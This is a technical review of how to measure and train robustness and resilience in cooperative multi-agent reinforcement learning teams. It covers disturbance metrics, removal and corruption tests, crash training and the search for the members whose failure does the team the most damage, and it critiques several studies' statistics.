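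Li, Mao and colleagues found both combinations among simulated quadrotors. One pair flew to its goals normally after an attack on its observations had ended, but couldn't hold position while the attack lasted. Another pair coped with extra obstacles, yet overshot the goal when it started a new episode close by, probably because it had rarely started there in training. (The headings in the paper's appendix seem to have swapped the two cases.)

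Both formulas average over disturbances, so they can hide a rare catastrophe. By this measure of robustness, the team that sometimes gets −14 beats the one that always gets 5. When the researchers summarise the effects of training choices, they also pull the most extreme values closer to the rest, which makes averages steadier but is odd when extremes are the concern. For changes to the environment, they report the worst of 50 episodes instead of an average, so this score isn't comparable with the others. Some of the quantities they varied, such as the penalty for a collision, change how the return is counted rather than what the team has to cope with.

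The resilience score also depends on how well a team resisted the disturbance. Each team starts its recovery from the states it reached itself, so a team that resisted well usually has less to recover from. Starting every team from the same set of disturbed states would isolate recovery. The score is defined for disturbances that end. When a member crashes permanently, the useful measurement is how much return the survivors regain once they have had time to reorganise.

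A single total also omits how long recovery takes. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed one at the onset, at the lowest point and at the end of recovery. In *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a system counts as resilient only if it acts well again within a maximum time and keeps doing so for a minimum time. The minimum time excludes a team that recovers briefly and fails again. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) adds a measure of the extra work that recovery takes, relative to the work that remained when the disturbance struck.

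Recovery scores can mislead when a team fails completely. Tjhay and colleagues measured the area between the normal and disturbed reward curves per 1,000 steps. The area was 109 under the learned attack and 146 under random errors with a 40% chance of a new error at each step, which makes the learned attack look milder. But the grid survived less than 30% as long under the learned attack, and a grid that has blacked out presumably adds no further steps to the comparison. Testers should report survival time alongside any per-step score.

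### What the 82,620 experiments found

Li, Mao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind among these sources, using about 230,000 GPU hours. Their 18 tasks come from four simulated environments: pairs of robot hands (six tasks), quadrotor swarms (six), traffic control (three) and voltage control in power networks (three). The largest voltage task has 38 members.

They trained teams with three algorithms. MAPPO is the shared-critic method described in the background. HAPPO is a related method for teams whose members differ. MADDPG trains policies that output one definite action and adds random noise to those actions throughout training.

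The 13 kinds of disturbance, which the paper calls uncertainties, break down as follows:

| Target | Methods | Scope | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise; a gradient attack on each step; a learned attack | One member or all | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions; the worst-looking action on each step; a learned adversarial policy | One member or all | 6 |
| Environment | Random changes to physical and scoring parameters | All | 1 |

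The study doesn't remove teammates or corrupt messages, so it can't show how teams cope with a teammate that crashes or lies over a communication channel. Each team got 27 scores: one without disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. With 34 variants of the training settings and five random seeds, that makes 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 scores. By the same formula, the number of trained teams is 5 × 18 × 34 = 3,060, though the formula has no separate factor for the three algorithms.

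**Normal performance predicts robustness only under mild disturbances.** For each kind of disturbance, the researchers correlated the teams' normal return with their return under that disturbance. The more harmful the disturbance, the weaker the correlation. This weakening followed severity closely, with a coefficient of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. (These two numbers describe the trend, not the correlation between normal and disturbed returns.)

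Arithmetic nearly guarantees part of the trend. Under a mild disturbance, a team's return is its normal return minus a little, so the two are bound to correlate. Under a very harmful one, most teams may do about equally badly, which leaves little variation to predict. Still, choosing the team with the best normal return is a poor way to prepare for a serious attack. The trend was also weak for corrupted actions (0.37, not statistically significant) until the researchers left out MADDPG, which performed unusually well under them.

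The best algorithm depended on the type of corruption, with MADDPG doing better under corrupted actions and MAPPO and HAPPO under corrupted observations. MADDPG adds constant noise to actions during training, which plausibly explains the first result. The researchers attribute the second to the central critic in MAPPO and HAPPO, but MADDPG has central critics too, so this can't be the full explanation.

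**Parameter sharing often did harm, but the evidence is not mainly about attacks.** Using one network for all members reduced performance overall (t(161) = 7.01, p < 0.001). One suggested reason, raised earlier, is that a weakness in a shared network is a weakness in every member. However, the test appears to pool normal return with robustness and resilience, since its 162 pairs match 18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 scores. (Even that count is puzzling, because HAPPO doesn't support sharing.) A team that learned the task badly would score lower on all three without being easier to attack.

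Further tests without disturbance support this reading. Sharing raised MAPPO's return on a three-marine StarCraft task from 11.6 to 18.6, but cut it from about 28,300 to 19,300 on a simulated running robot whose six joints were separate members. Marines can use the same policy, but the joints need different ones. When the researchers combined the best settings for each task, sharing helped in traffic control, where the members are alike. They recommend sharing for teams of similar members and advise against it for mixed teams.

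In half of the 18 tasks, changing one training setting affected performance more than changing the algorithm, so a robustness comparison between two algorithms means little unless the tester reports the settings. The researchers also gained 13.6% in robustness by saving the best version of a team during training instead of the last one. But they chose that version by its combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, so some gain on those scores was almost guaranteed. A tester who selects a team this way should use one set of disturbances to select it and a fresh set for the reported result.

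### Are single-member and all-member robustness really "uncorrelated"?

The study describes disturbances to one member and disturbances to all members as "uncorrelated". Taken literally, this means a team's score on one gives no information about its score on the other, which the analysis doesn't show.

Li, Mao and colleagues correlated the scores for every pair of disturbances and then tested whether scope affected the correlations. The effect was significant at the 5% level for both robustness (F(1,142) = 4.36) and resilience (F = 7.00). But correlations can differ significantly without any of them being zero. Averages of 0.8 and 0.6 could produce the same result. To support "uncorrelated", the paper would have to report correlations close to zero between the two scopes. In their slides, the researchers make the weaker claim that robustness "can not generalize" across scopes.

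The effect is also small. Converting the F values into shares of variance explained, here with F/(F + 142), gives about 3% for robustness and 5% for resilience. The disturbance's target (observations, actions or the environment) explains more, about 11% and 16% by the equivalent calculation. *AgentPerturb*, a 2026 benchmark of single language-model agents, is consistent with this. Disturbances with the same target had more similar effects than disturbances that shared only a type.

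The statistical significance is also questionable. The figure of 142 implies 144 observations, but the 12 disturbances that have a scope form only 66 distinct pairs, and the paper doesn't explain where the rest come from. If the analysis counted each pair twice, the F values should be about half as large, roughly 2 and 3.5, and neither would reach the usual threshold of about 4.

The disturbance budget was 0.2 for a single member and 0.1 per member for the whole team, so every comparison between the two scopes also involves a difference in severity. The total alteration is the same in a team of two, but in the 38-member voltage task it is 3.8 for the whole team and 0.2 for a single member. For the learned attack on a single member's actions, the main text gives a probability of 0.2, but the appendix gives 1, meaning complete control. The study found that correlations weaken as disturbances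 become more severe, so different budgets could lower the correlation between scopes even if scope had no effect.

A cleaner test would try both budgets at both scopes, then add a version in which the whole team shares the single member's total budget. It still isn't safe to skip a scope. The researchers mention that teams trained with M3DDPG, an algorithm that prepares them for small disturbances to everyone, failed when one member suffered a large disturbance. Even a perfect correlation would only mean that both tests rank teams in the same order, so the top team could still lose 5% of its return in one test and 80% in the other.

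### Checking that the task requires inference

False observations can't affect a team that ignores its observations, so high robustness can mean that the task is too easy. The blind-team comparison from the background section shows whether observations matter. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, a benchmark audit by Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, adds ways to check whether members need to remember what they saw and whether they depend on what their teammates know.

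The memory check compared each team's returns across ten pairs of training runs, one with memory and one without, using the same seed within each pair. Memory counted as useful if it raised the return significantly and the members' actions depended on their history. The teammate check estimated how much one member's history helps predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own history predicts.

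| Environment | Memory raises the return | A teammate's history helps predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-like combat, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| StarCraft-like combat, randomised | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Robot bodies with joints split among members | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, a card game with hidden hands | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, a cooking game, everything visible | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
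| Overcooked, second version, some information hidden | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 |

Actions depended on history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the return in only 16, so showing that members use their memory doesn't show that they need it. Memory matters more in the particle tasks than their reputation suggests. It helped even in cooperative navigation, which is usually classed as fully observable, perhaps because a member can see where its teammates are but not where they intend to go.

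The results depend on the trained teams as well as the tasks. Playing Hanabi well requires inferring hidden cards, so its zeros more likely mean that these algorithms failed to learn how. The second column is also less reliable than the memory check, because its test was lenient. Tessera and colleagues counted a dependence as real if it exceeded the average result on shuffled data, which would often happen by chance, and they took the highest value over all members and algorithms.

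They also added noise to the observations in two particle tasks, and returns fell more in the task where actions depended more strongly on current observations. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the result is consistent with the concern that a team may lose little under false observations because its policy hardly uses its observations.

In all of these comparisons, every member was working. In the two-button task, memory helps only after the partner crashes, when it becomes essential. A tester should therefore compare teams with and without memory both in normal operation and under the failure being tested. If memory makes no difference in either case, the task is a poor test of how partial observability affects robustness, whatever the team's score.

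### A reporting template

The nine scouts from the previous section, four of whom report only through a relay, show what the main results should look like. Corrupted scouts always report the opposite of the truth, and a corrupted relay also falsifies the reports it passes on. The table gives the probability that the team is right:

| Members affected | Removed at random | Removed, worst choice | Corrupted at random | Corrupted, worst choice |
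|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 95.9% | 89.6% | 83.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 89.6% | 66.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 43.7% | 0% |

Plotting each worst-choice column against the number of members affected gives a removal curve or a corruption curve. Publishing only the first column would make the team look barely affected by the loss of three members and would leave out the zeros in the last column.

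These curves are estimates for a trained team, and they often shouldn't be expressed as a percentage of normal return. In the two-button task, the normal return is 6 and the return after an unnoticed crash is −14, which gives a meaningless −233%. A better scale sets a floor at 0% and the normal return at 100%. If the floor is −20, the return when the robots touch neither button, the team keeps (−14 + 20)/(6 + 20) = 23% after the crash. Li, Mao and colleagues use the return of an untrained team as the floor, which works for most tasks.

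The tester should also report the search effort behind the worst-choice columns, because a search can miss the most harmful set of members or the most harmful behaviour. This includes how many sets of members the tester tried out of how many possible, how long each attack trained, and from how many starting points. Showing how the lowest return changed with search effort also helps. If it was still falling when the search stopped, the reported minimum is probably too high.

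Finally, results vary between training runs, and five seeds are a small sample. Even if one method beats another in all five matched pairs, a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which Tessera and colleagues use for their memory check, gives p = 1/32, or about 0.03. If a single pair goes the other way, the result is usually no longer significant. Showing every seed is more informative than a mean with an error bar, because four robust teams and one that collapses still have a respectable average. Anyone planning to deploy a particular team needs that team's curves rather than the average for its training method.

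| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Team | Algorithm, training settings, shared or separate networks, and how the tester chose the saved version |
| Task check | Returns of a blind team and a team without memory, in normal operation and under the failure |
| Failure | What fails, when, for how long, and whether the affected members change |
| Budget | Limit per member and per step, the total over the team, and the reason for the limit |
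| Scale | Normal return and floor |
| Removal | Mean over random sets of k members, and the lowest return found, for each k |
| Corruption | The same two figures for each k, with one member and all members tested at matching budgets |
| Recovery | Return after the disturbance ends, time to recover, how long recovery lasts, and survival time |
| Search effort | Sets tried, attacks used, training steps, restarts, and whether the minimum was still falling |
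| Spread | Every training seed separately, the number of episodes per result, and a rerun of the worst case with new seeds |

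## Testing how well a team copes with lost members

A team that loses a member often loses much more than that member's work, because the others don't adapt. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated pursuers to catch a fleeing prey, with no failures during training. The team succeeded in 87.2% of episodes when all three pursuers worked, but in only 38.2% when one failed at step 5. In one such episode, the other two got close to the prey, then wandered in place until it escaped. Tolerance of loss often has to be trained, so a tester should measure it rather than assume that a large team can cope with losing members.

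### Choosing what removal means

Researchers use "crash", "fault" and "dropout" for quite different events:

| What the lost member does | Typical cause | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Motor failure, frozen software | Its body can still block a path or draw enemy fire |
| Vanishes | Destroyed, or taken out of service | The task may change too, since enemies have one target fewer |
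| Falls silent but keeps moving | Radio failure | Matters only if teammates use its messages |
| Acts at random | Faulty controller | It stays active, so this is mild corruption |

The last row causes the most confusion. In Zhao and colleagues' two-button task, crashed robots stand still, but in their StarCraft battles, crashed units act at random. Teammates react to these random actions. In one recorded battle, a marine acting at random disrupted a neighbour, which then stopped acting sensibly too. Random reports also did more harm than silence among the nine scouts. But random action can also do less harm than idleness, because a StarCraft unit that acts at random sometimes shoots an enemy. A tester should run both versions and report the results separately.

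The tester should remove members at the start and at several later steps, because the timing of a loss also affects how well the team copes. A member that is missing from the start leaves the survivors the most work but also the most time to reorganise. When a member fails halfway, the others have already committed to particular jobs.

The remaining members may be told of the loss, see it for themselves, or have to infer it. Running the same removal with and without an announcement separates the team's ability to notice a loss from its ability to reorganise after it.

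### Running the test

1. Measure the normal return over a fixed set of starting states and random seeds.
2. Remove each member in turn and replay the same starting states.
3. Remove every pair. A team of nine has 36 pairs, and a team of 27 has 351.
4. Repeat the most harmful removals at other times, and with the loss announced or hidden.
5. Train a smaller team from the start and compare it with the survivors.

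Testing the loss of pairs matters because members can cover for each other. Suppose that losing either one of two scouts lowers the team's score by 1 point, while losing both lowers it by 12. A test that removed only one member at a time would make each scout look dispensable.

Fixing the number of lost members is better than giving each member a probability of crashing. With three members and a crash rate of 10%, nobody crashes in 73% of episodes, so the average score mostly reflects how the full team performs. The tester also needs plenty of episodes. At a win rate of 70%, 128 episodes give a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether losing one member lowers the win rate by 5 points more than losing another.

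### The two-button experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained one pair of robots with ordinary QMIX and another with crashes added, for 2 million steps each. Both pairs touched both buttons when nothing went wrong. The researchers then made one robot stand still for the whole episode.

The robot trained with QMIX took the shortest path to its own button and then wandered aimlessly. The robot trained with crashes touched its own button and then went on to the other one.

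Neither robot could see its partner, so the difference came from training with crashes, which gave the robot practice in games that continued after it had touched its own button. The extra skill has no downside in this task, because a robot can always head for the second button, and the game ends if its partner gets there first. In other tasks, a team may have to choose between working efficiently and covering for the possible loss of a member.

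### Separating lost manpower from lost coordination

Fewer members can usually do less, however well they cooperate. Let J(full) be the normal return, J(survivors) the return after a removal, and J(small) the return of a team of the reduced size that trained at that size. Then

J(full) − J(survivors) = [J(full) − J(small)] + [J(small) − J(survivors)].

The first bracket is lost manpower and the second is lost coordination, which better training could in principle recover.

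In the earlier two-button example, the full pair scored 6 and an unprepared survivor scored −14. If a robot trained alone touches the near button on step 4 and the far one six steps later, it scores 10 − 8 = 2. Only 4 of the 20 points lost would then be due to lost manpower, and the other 16 to lost coordination.

This calculation is only as good as the smaller team. Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026), in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four agents to collect objects on a grid, then copied one agent's policy into a team of three. The three collected 117.6 objects on average, against 117.8 for a three-agent team trained from scratch, which suggests no coordination loss at all. But the team trained from scratch had 10,000 training episodes and the copied policy had 30,000. When the researchers trained a copied team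 for another 10,000 episodes at its new size, it collected 133.8. By that standard the untrained copies fell 12% short. (Some of this gap reflects selection, since the extra training began from the best of the four policies and the 117.6 averages over all of them.)

Training at the reduced size isn't always the best reference either. *Evaluating Generalization and Transfer Capacity of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guresti and Ure, 2021) trained teams of several sizes and tested each at every size. In a hunting task, five predators scored 42.0 when trained as five, 22.1 when trained as 20, and 6.7 when trained as 50. But two predators scored 4.6 with a policy trained for five and only −2.0 with one trained for two. A tester who has the resources should train at several sizes and use the best result at the reduced size as J(small).

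The same experiment found almost no coordination loss in a traffic task. Five cars got through without a collision 97% of the time if they had trained as five and 99% if they had trained as 20. Cars mainly have to avoid each other, which is presumably easier with fewer cars, while predators have to hunt together. In both tasks the smaller team was small from the start, so these results don't cover losing members partway through.

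### Training with crashes, and how often to crash

Zhao and colleagues add crashes to the Dec-POMDP through a crash rate α. At the start of each episode, each member crashes with probability α, independently of the others, and stays crashed until the end. They call this model a crashed Dec-POMDP. A program they call the coach sets α during training. It can keep the rate fixed, raise it steadily, or adapt it to the team's performance eₜ by the rule

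αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + ρ (1[eₜ ≥ β] − αₜ),

where β is a target, such as a win rate of 65%, ρ sets the step size, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if the team meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. With ρ = 0.003 and α = 0.05, meeting the target raises the rate to 0.0529 and missing it lowers the rate to 0.0499.

The upward step is much larger, so the rate stops drifting only when the team meets its target with probability α. The coach therefore keeps making the task harder until the team usually misses its target. A crash rate that hovers around 5% means the team meets the target about one time in 20.

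A resampling step discards any draw in which more than nα of the n members crash, where α is the crash rate. This limit is presumably rounded up, since otherwise a team of eight would never train with a crash when α is below 1/8.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on four StarCraft scenarios with five training seeds each. Stalkers and marines shoot from a distance, and zealots fight at close range. Each cell gives the win rate at test crash rates of 1% and 10%:

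| Scenario | Ordinary QMIX | Trained at a fixed 10% | Trained with the adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 67.0% / 56.9% | 86.9% / 74.8% | 88.6% / 79.2% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against the same | 85.3% / 43.6% | 83.6% / 48.1% | 88.0% / 51.7% |
| 8 marines against 5 zealots | 94.1% / 71.6% | 90.0% / 78.0% | 94.2% / 81.1% |
| 8 stalkers against 3 stalkers and 5 zealots | 88.6% / 68.6% | 88.9% / 70.0% | 93.9% / 71.3% |

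The first row shows the largest gain, but most of it has little to do with crashes. The adaptive team leads by 22.3 points at a crash rate of 10%, and it already leads by 21.6 points at 1%, where all three stalkers work normally in 97% of episodes. Training with crashes seems to have made this team better at the game in general, perhaps because the harder task made it learn more than a simple winning tactic. The marines are better evidence of crash tolerance, because their two teams are level at 1% and the adaptive one leads by 9.5 points at 10%.

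The case for adapting the crash rate is weaker than the case for training with crashes. The adaptive method had the highest average in every test, but only after the researchers searched for good values of β and ρ. They report seven combinations for the first scenario, and only two beat training at a fixed 10% when tested at a 10% crash rate. Training with crashes can also hurt performance, as marines trained at a fixed 1% did worse than ordinary QMIX at every test rate.

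### When teammates know who has failed

Shi and colleagues study pursuers facing a more complete failure, in which a faulty member can't move, observe or communicate. Their method first marks the failure in the data by replacing the faulty member's observation with a conspicuously large number and giving each teammate a status code that distinguishes "fault" from "out of communication range".

Both the policies and the critics then use attention, which computes a weight for each piece of information and lets the network learn when to change those weights. The researchers show the learned weights for one task, in which a teammate must recover the cargo if the pursuer carrying it fails. When the pursuer without cargo failed, the critics shifted weight away from it. When the carrier failed, the policy of the teammate that had to go back put nearly all its weight on the carrier until the teammate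 had recovered the cargo.

Training also replays the stored experiences that the networks currently predict or handle worst. These are often the steps after a failure, which vary more than the steps before it. Late in training, this selection rule picked post-failure steps nearly 30% more often than uniform sampling would. In the hardest task, where the survivors had to stop patrolling and chase an attacker, the method learned nothing useful without this rule.

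With the full method, the completion rate depended only mildly on when the failure happened:

| Failure at step | Completion rate over 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 77.0% |
| 15 | 79.8% |
| 20 | 80.8% |
| 25 | 84.6% |
| No failure | 84.1% |

The paper doesn't specify which of its tasks these figures describe, so the contrast with 38.2% is only a rough guide to the improvement. The survivors also learn of a loss from the status code, so these tests measure how well a team reorganises once it knows about the loss. They provide little evidence of how well a team would cope if it had to detect the loss itself.

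Shi and colleagues also tried M3DDPG, which prepares each agent for small harmful changes in its teammates' actions. It did worse than their own method in every task where they compared the two. Training agents to handle slightly wrong teammates evidently doesn't make a team robust to losing members.

### Varying the size of the team instead

A result from November 2026 suggests that some teams don't need to practise failures. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained drones to collect data from ground sensors in missions with between one and eight drones. An attention-based network ignored empty drone slots, so one policy could serve every team size.

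The policy trained without failures completed 99.6% of missions when no drones failed, and 99.7% when each drone had a 0.2% chance of failing at every step. Training with failures did not consistently improve on this. But the test was mild, because missions took about 31 seconds on average. If a step lasts one second, a given drone had only about a 6% chance of failing before the end.

A tougher comparison started with five drones and raised the failure probability as high as 1. The success rate fell sharply for a policy trained only in teams of five but stayed high for the policy trained in teams of varied sizes. At a probability of 1, every drone but one disappears after the first step, because the simulator always spares the last. The survivor then flies a solo mission, which the policy trained at varied sizes has already practiced.

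Success here means finishing within 500 seconds, so the success rate doesn't show how much slower a small team is. In another test by Lamenza and colleagues, five drones needed 46 seconds on average, one drone needed 119, and two needed 149. Losing one drone from the team of two would therefore have made the mission faster. This odd result may be an accident of training, since they trained only one policy per condition.

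Training with varied team sizes was probably enough because the losses were visible. A lost drone disappears from the others' observations at once, so after one loss a team of five sees what a team of four would see. The policy also has no memory, so observations from before the loss can't affect its actions. In the two-button task, training a robot alone some of the time would be equivalent to training with crashes. Varied sizes prepare a team less well for a loss it can't see, or for a dead teammate that stays in the way.

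Mguni and colleagues report a less reassuring recent result, although their malfunctioning members act randomly or harmfully instead of stopping. In a traffic task, the return of ordinary QMIX fell quickly as malfunctions became more frequent. Their training method raised the return of a three-marine StarCraft team by 115%, but only from 1.14 to 2.45. If the usual StarCraft scale applies, with a maximum of about 20, the trained team still did very badly.

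The evidence up to late 2026 supports training for loss but doesn't establish a single best way to do it. Training with varied team sizes is an easy first attempt when survivors can see who is missing. When they can't, the training should include hidden failures.

### Estimating the damage before anyone drops out

A tester with a simulator can remove members, but operators of a real system may not want to switch any off. For such cases, Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli (2024) show in *Model-Free Learning and Optimal Policy Design in Multi-Agent MDPs* how to use records of the complete team to estimate its performance after a loss.

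They use importance sampling. Suppose the records come from a policy π and the tester wants to evaluate another policy φ. Each recorded return gets the weight

w = ∏ₜ φ(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ),

so episodes that φ would have produced more often count for more. To evaluate a smaller team, the method leaves out the missing members' rewards and averages over the states those members would have been in.

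A team of N members has 2ᴺ possible sets of survivors. To avoid evaluating each set, the method multiplies each member's reward by its probability of staying. This gives a single model, the "robust MDP", for finding a policy that does well on average over all possible losses.

In one simulation, a team of four lost two members. A policy designed for the remaining pair achieved 42% of the earlier value, the robust policy 37%, and the unchanged policy 22%. Because 42% is the best the pair could do, the effects of lost manpower and poor coordination can be separated unusually clearly. Losing manpower reduced the value by 58 percentage points, and keeping the old policy reduced it by another 20. Before the loss, the robust policy had achieved 95% of the best possible value, so preparing for dropout lowered the full team's performance only slightly.

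Those percentages come from a fully known model. In a separate test with five members, the estimate from recorded data came close to the true value. The method assumes that a central planner sees the whole state, that the dropout probabilities are known, and that the team reward is a sum of separate rewards that each depend on one member alone. It also assumes that survivors behave as they did before, averaged over whatever the missing member used to do. These assumptions are strong, and a StarCraft team violates several of them.

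The weights can also grow quickly with episode length. If φ makes each recorded action 10% more likely than π does, the weight is 6.7 after 20 steps and nearly 14,000 after 100, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. And if a team always picks its highest-valued action, its records contain no examples of the alternatives. For most learning teams, this method is better for choosing which removals to try first in a simulator than for replacing the test.

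### What a good removal score leaves untested

A removal test checks whether the remaining members can take over missing work, but not whether they would act on false information, because a removed member sends none. Li and colleagues found that performance under normal conditions is a poor guide to robustness to severe disturbances, and there is no good reason to expect a removal score to be a better one. None of the removal studies above tested the same teams against an adversary.

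The score also covers only the losses the tester tried. A team that survives any single loss may fail when a software fault stops half its members at once. Members that drop out and return, or work at half speed, need separate tests.

Some features that help a team survive a loss could also help an attacker. The pursuers in Shi and colleagues' work rely on a status code, and in the cargo task a "fault" code sends a healthy pursuer back to its teammate. If a corrupted member could send that code while still working, it could pull the pursuer away from the chase at any time. A tester can check for this by sending a false fault report mid-episode and measuring how much return the team loses.

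## Finding the members whose failure costs the team most

Suppose a team of ten can keep working after losing any two members except one particular pair. There are 45 possible pairs. A tester who draws 20 of them at random, with replacement, misses that pair with probability (44/45)²⁰, or about 64%. Avoiding repeats lowers this to 56%. Even if there were six pairs whose loss would make the team fail, 20 draws with replacement would miss all six about 6% of the time.

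In a team of 10, testing all 45 pairs is best because it is certain to find the fatal one, whereas random sampling would need 134 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. Testing every set is impractical in larger teams, since there are 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 members out of 64 and about 4 × 10²² ways to choose 18 out of 144. Random draws can still find a fairly bad set in a large team, because 59 draws have a 95% chance of including one of the worst 5% of sets, but they don't show how much worse the worst set is.

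### Choosing the members and their behaviour

In a removal test, the tester only has to choose who stops. In a corruption test, each set of members also has its own worst behaviour, so there are two problems, one inside the other:

lowest return = min over sets K of k members [ min over adversarial policies σ of J(K, σ) ],

where J(K, σ) is the expected team return when the members in K follow σ. The inner minimum means training an adversarial policy, which can take hours for each set. At 1.6 hours per set, roughly the training time for a 64-member team in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trying every set of eight would take about 800,000 years.

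The outer choice is hard even if the inner problem takes no computation to solve. The paper's proof that it is NP-hard uses a team in which each member can disable certain jobs, and the damage is the number of different jobs disabled. Choosing the worst k members is then the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. The difficulty is that several members may be able to disable the same job. For example, if member A can disable jobs 1, 2, 3 and 4, member B can disable 1, 2 and 5, and member C can disable 3, 4 and 6, then A is the most harmful alone. But A and either of the others disable only five jobs, while B and C together disable all six.

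A greedy search builds a set of failed members one at a time, always adding the member whose failure does the most extra damage. In coverage problems it always achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible damage. That guarantee does not hold when members can fill in for each other. In the earlier example, losing either of two scouts does 1 point of damage, and losing both does 12. Suppose the team also has a third scout whose loss always adds 2 points. A greedy search for the worst pair picks the third scout first, then one of the other two, and finds 3 points of damage instead of 12.

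The hardness result applies when k can grow with the team. If k stays at two, a team of 144 has only 10,296 pairs, which is a lot of adversaries to train but a manageable number of removal tests.

### Predicting damage from ordinary play

The method in the same paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains an adversary only for the set it finally selects. It is designed for large teams in which each member responds to the average state and behaviour of the others instead of tracking them individually (a mean-field model). The procedure has five steps:

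1. Record 100 episodes of the healthy team. In a pilot study, further episodes didn't improve the results.
2. Learn from these recordings how valuable each action is to a member in normal play. Call these values Q.
3. Learn a second value, V, that predicts a member's return when an adversary controls part of the team.
4. Use V to select k members, one at a time.
5. Train an adversarial policy for the selected members and measure the real team return.

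Step 3 replaces the costly inner problem with a penalty. The researchers derive it with the Fenchel–Rockafellar transform, a tool from convex analysis, and train V to satisfy

V = r + γV′ − (ε + ξ + εξ)‖Q‖.

Here r is the reward, V′ is the value at the next step, and ‖Q‖ measures the overall size of the member's action values. In the main experiments ε is 1 for a corrupted member and 0 for a healthy one, and ξ is the corrupted share of the team. With 18 of 144 members corrupted, ξ is 0.125. A healthy member then loses 0.125‖Q‖ per step because its teammates are unreliable, and a corrupted member loses 1.25‖Q‖.

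In step 4, the greedy version adds the member that most lowers the average V across the team. Choosing 18 of 144 members this way takes 2,439 comparisons, each of which needs only a quick calculation, not a training run. The learned version uses reinforcement learning to train a selector that maximises the total drop after all k choices, so it can choose a member that lowers V less at first if the full set then lowers it more.

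The researchers prove that solving the two problems separately gives the same answer as solving them together, but the proof assumes the predicted damage is exact. The prediction is more like a pessimistic limit, because the penalty depends on how large the action values are, not on how much they differ. If every action available to a member is worth 10, corrupting its choice does no immediate harm, yet the penalty is the same as if one action were worth 10 and another −10. The recordings also contain only healthy play, so V has to extrapolate to the situations a serious attack creates.

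Despite this, the predictions matched actual damage closely. Across selections of corrupted members, the correlation between the predicted value and the return under a fully trained attack was 0.97 in one environment and 0.91 in another. If those selections differed in size, part of the correlation would just reflect that more corrupted members do more harm.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the method in three environments: Battle, where two armies fight on a grid; Taxi, where cabs spread out to match demand across a city; and Vicsek, a simulated flock that follows hand-written rules. They used two team sizes and three numbers of corrupted members in each environment, for 18 tasks in total. An adversary fully controlled the selected members, who stayed the same throughout an episode.

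The comparison included random selection, selection of the best-connected members, and three search methods. One trained the selector and the attack together. Another, PIANO, came from research on influence in social networks. The third was the evolutionary search from *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023), which was designed for small teams.

Battle gives the clearest results. Each cell shows the mean return and its spread over five seeds, and a lower return means a more damaging selection:

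| Team size, number corrupted | Random | Best connected | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 8 | 298 ± 77 | 305 ± 45 | 288 ± 9 | 282 ± 17 |
| 64, 16 | 97 ± 35 | 94 ± 35 | 72 ± 20 | 78 ± 2 |
| 64, 32 | −153 ± 27 | −161 ± 75 | −214 ± 43 | −930 ± 63 |
| 144, 18 | 731 ± 117 | 693 ± 99 | 611 ± 31 | 505 ± 31 |
| 144, 36 | 250 ± 120 | 141 ± 77 | 86 ± 35 | 86 ± 39 |
| 144, 72 | −1,809 ± 131 | −2,015 ± 671 | −2,580 ± 256 | −2,838 ± 483 |

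With 18 of 144 members corrupted, the return was 730.65 when those members were chosen at random and 505.34 when a learned method chose them. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A test that corrupted 18 members at random would have overestimated the worst-case return by at least 225 points.

With 8 of 64 corrupted, the gap is 17 points, or about half a standard error, and the gap with 16 of 64 is also within the noise. The −930 is suspicious because it is more than 700 points below the greedy result, while the two versions are much closer in every other row for this team size. It could be a real collapse that only the learned selector found, but it needs a rerun before anyone relies on it.

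Both versions had better averages than every alternative in 17 of the 18 tasks. Greedy selection beat random selection in all 18. Several of the gaps are small, but such a consistent result would be very unlikely if selection made no difference. The learned version beat the greedy one in 10 tasks, which is weak evidence that the extra training is worthwhile.

The method's only loss was in Taxi, with 16 of 100 cabs corrupted. Evolutionary search scored 140.76 and choosing the best-connected cabs scored 141.19, where lower scores mean more damage to the team. The method's greedy version scored 153.97, and its learned version scored 186.62, which was worse than random selection at 172.00.

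The researchers mark lower Taxi scores as more damaging, yet these scores rise steeply as more cabs are corrupted. With random selection in the 50-cab team, the score is 33.9 with 4 corrupted cabs, 109.94 with 16 and 617.09 with 36. An ordinary team return would fall. The paper doesn't explain the rise, so the scores can't show how damage changes with the number of corrupted cabs. They can only rank selection methods for the same number of corrupted cabs, and only if lower scores do mean more damage. Vicsek scores also rise with the number of corrupted members, but that is consistent with the researchers marking higher Vicsek scores as more damaging.

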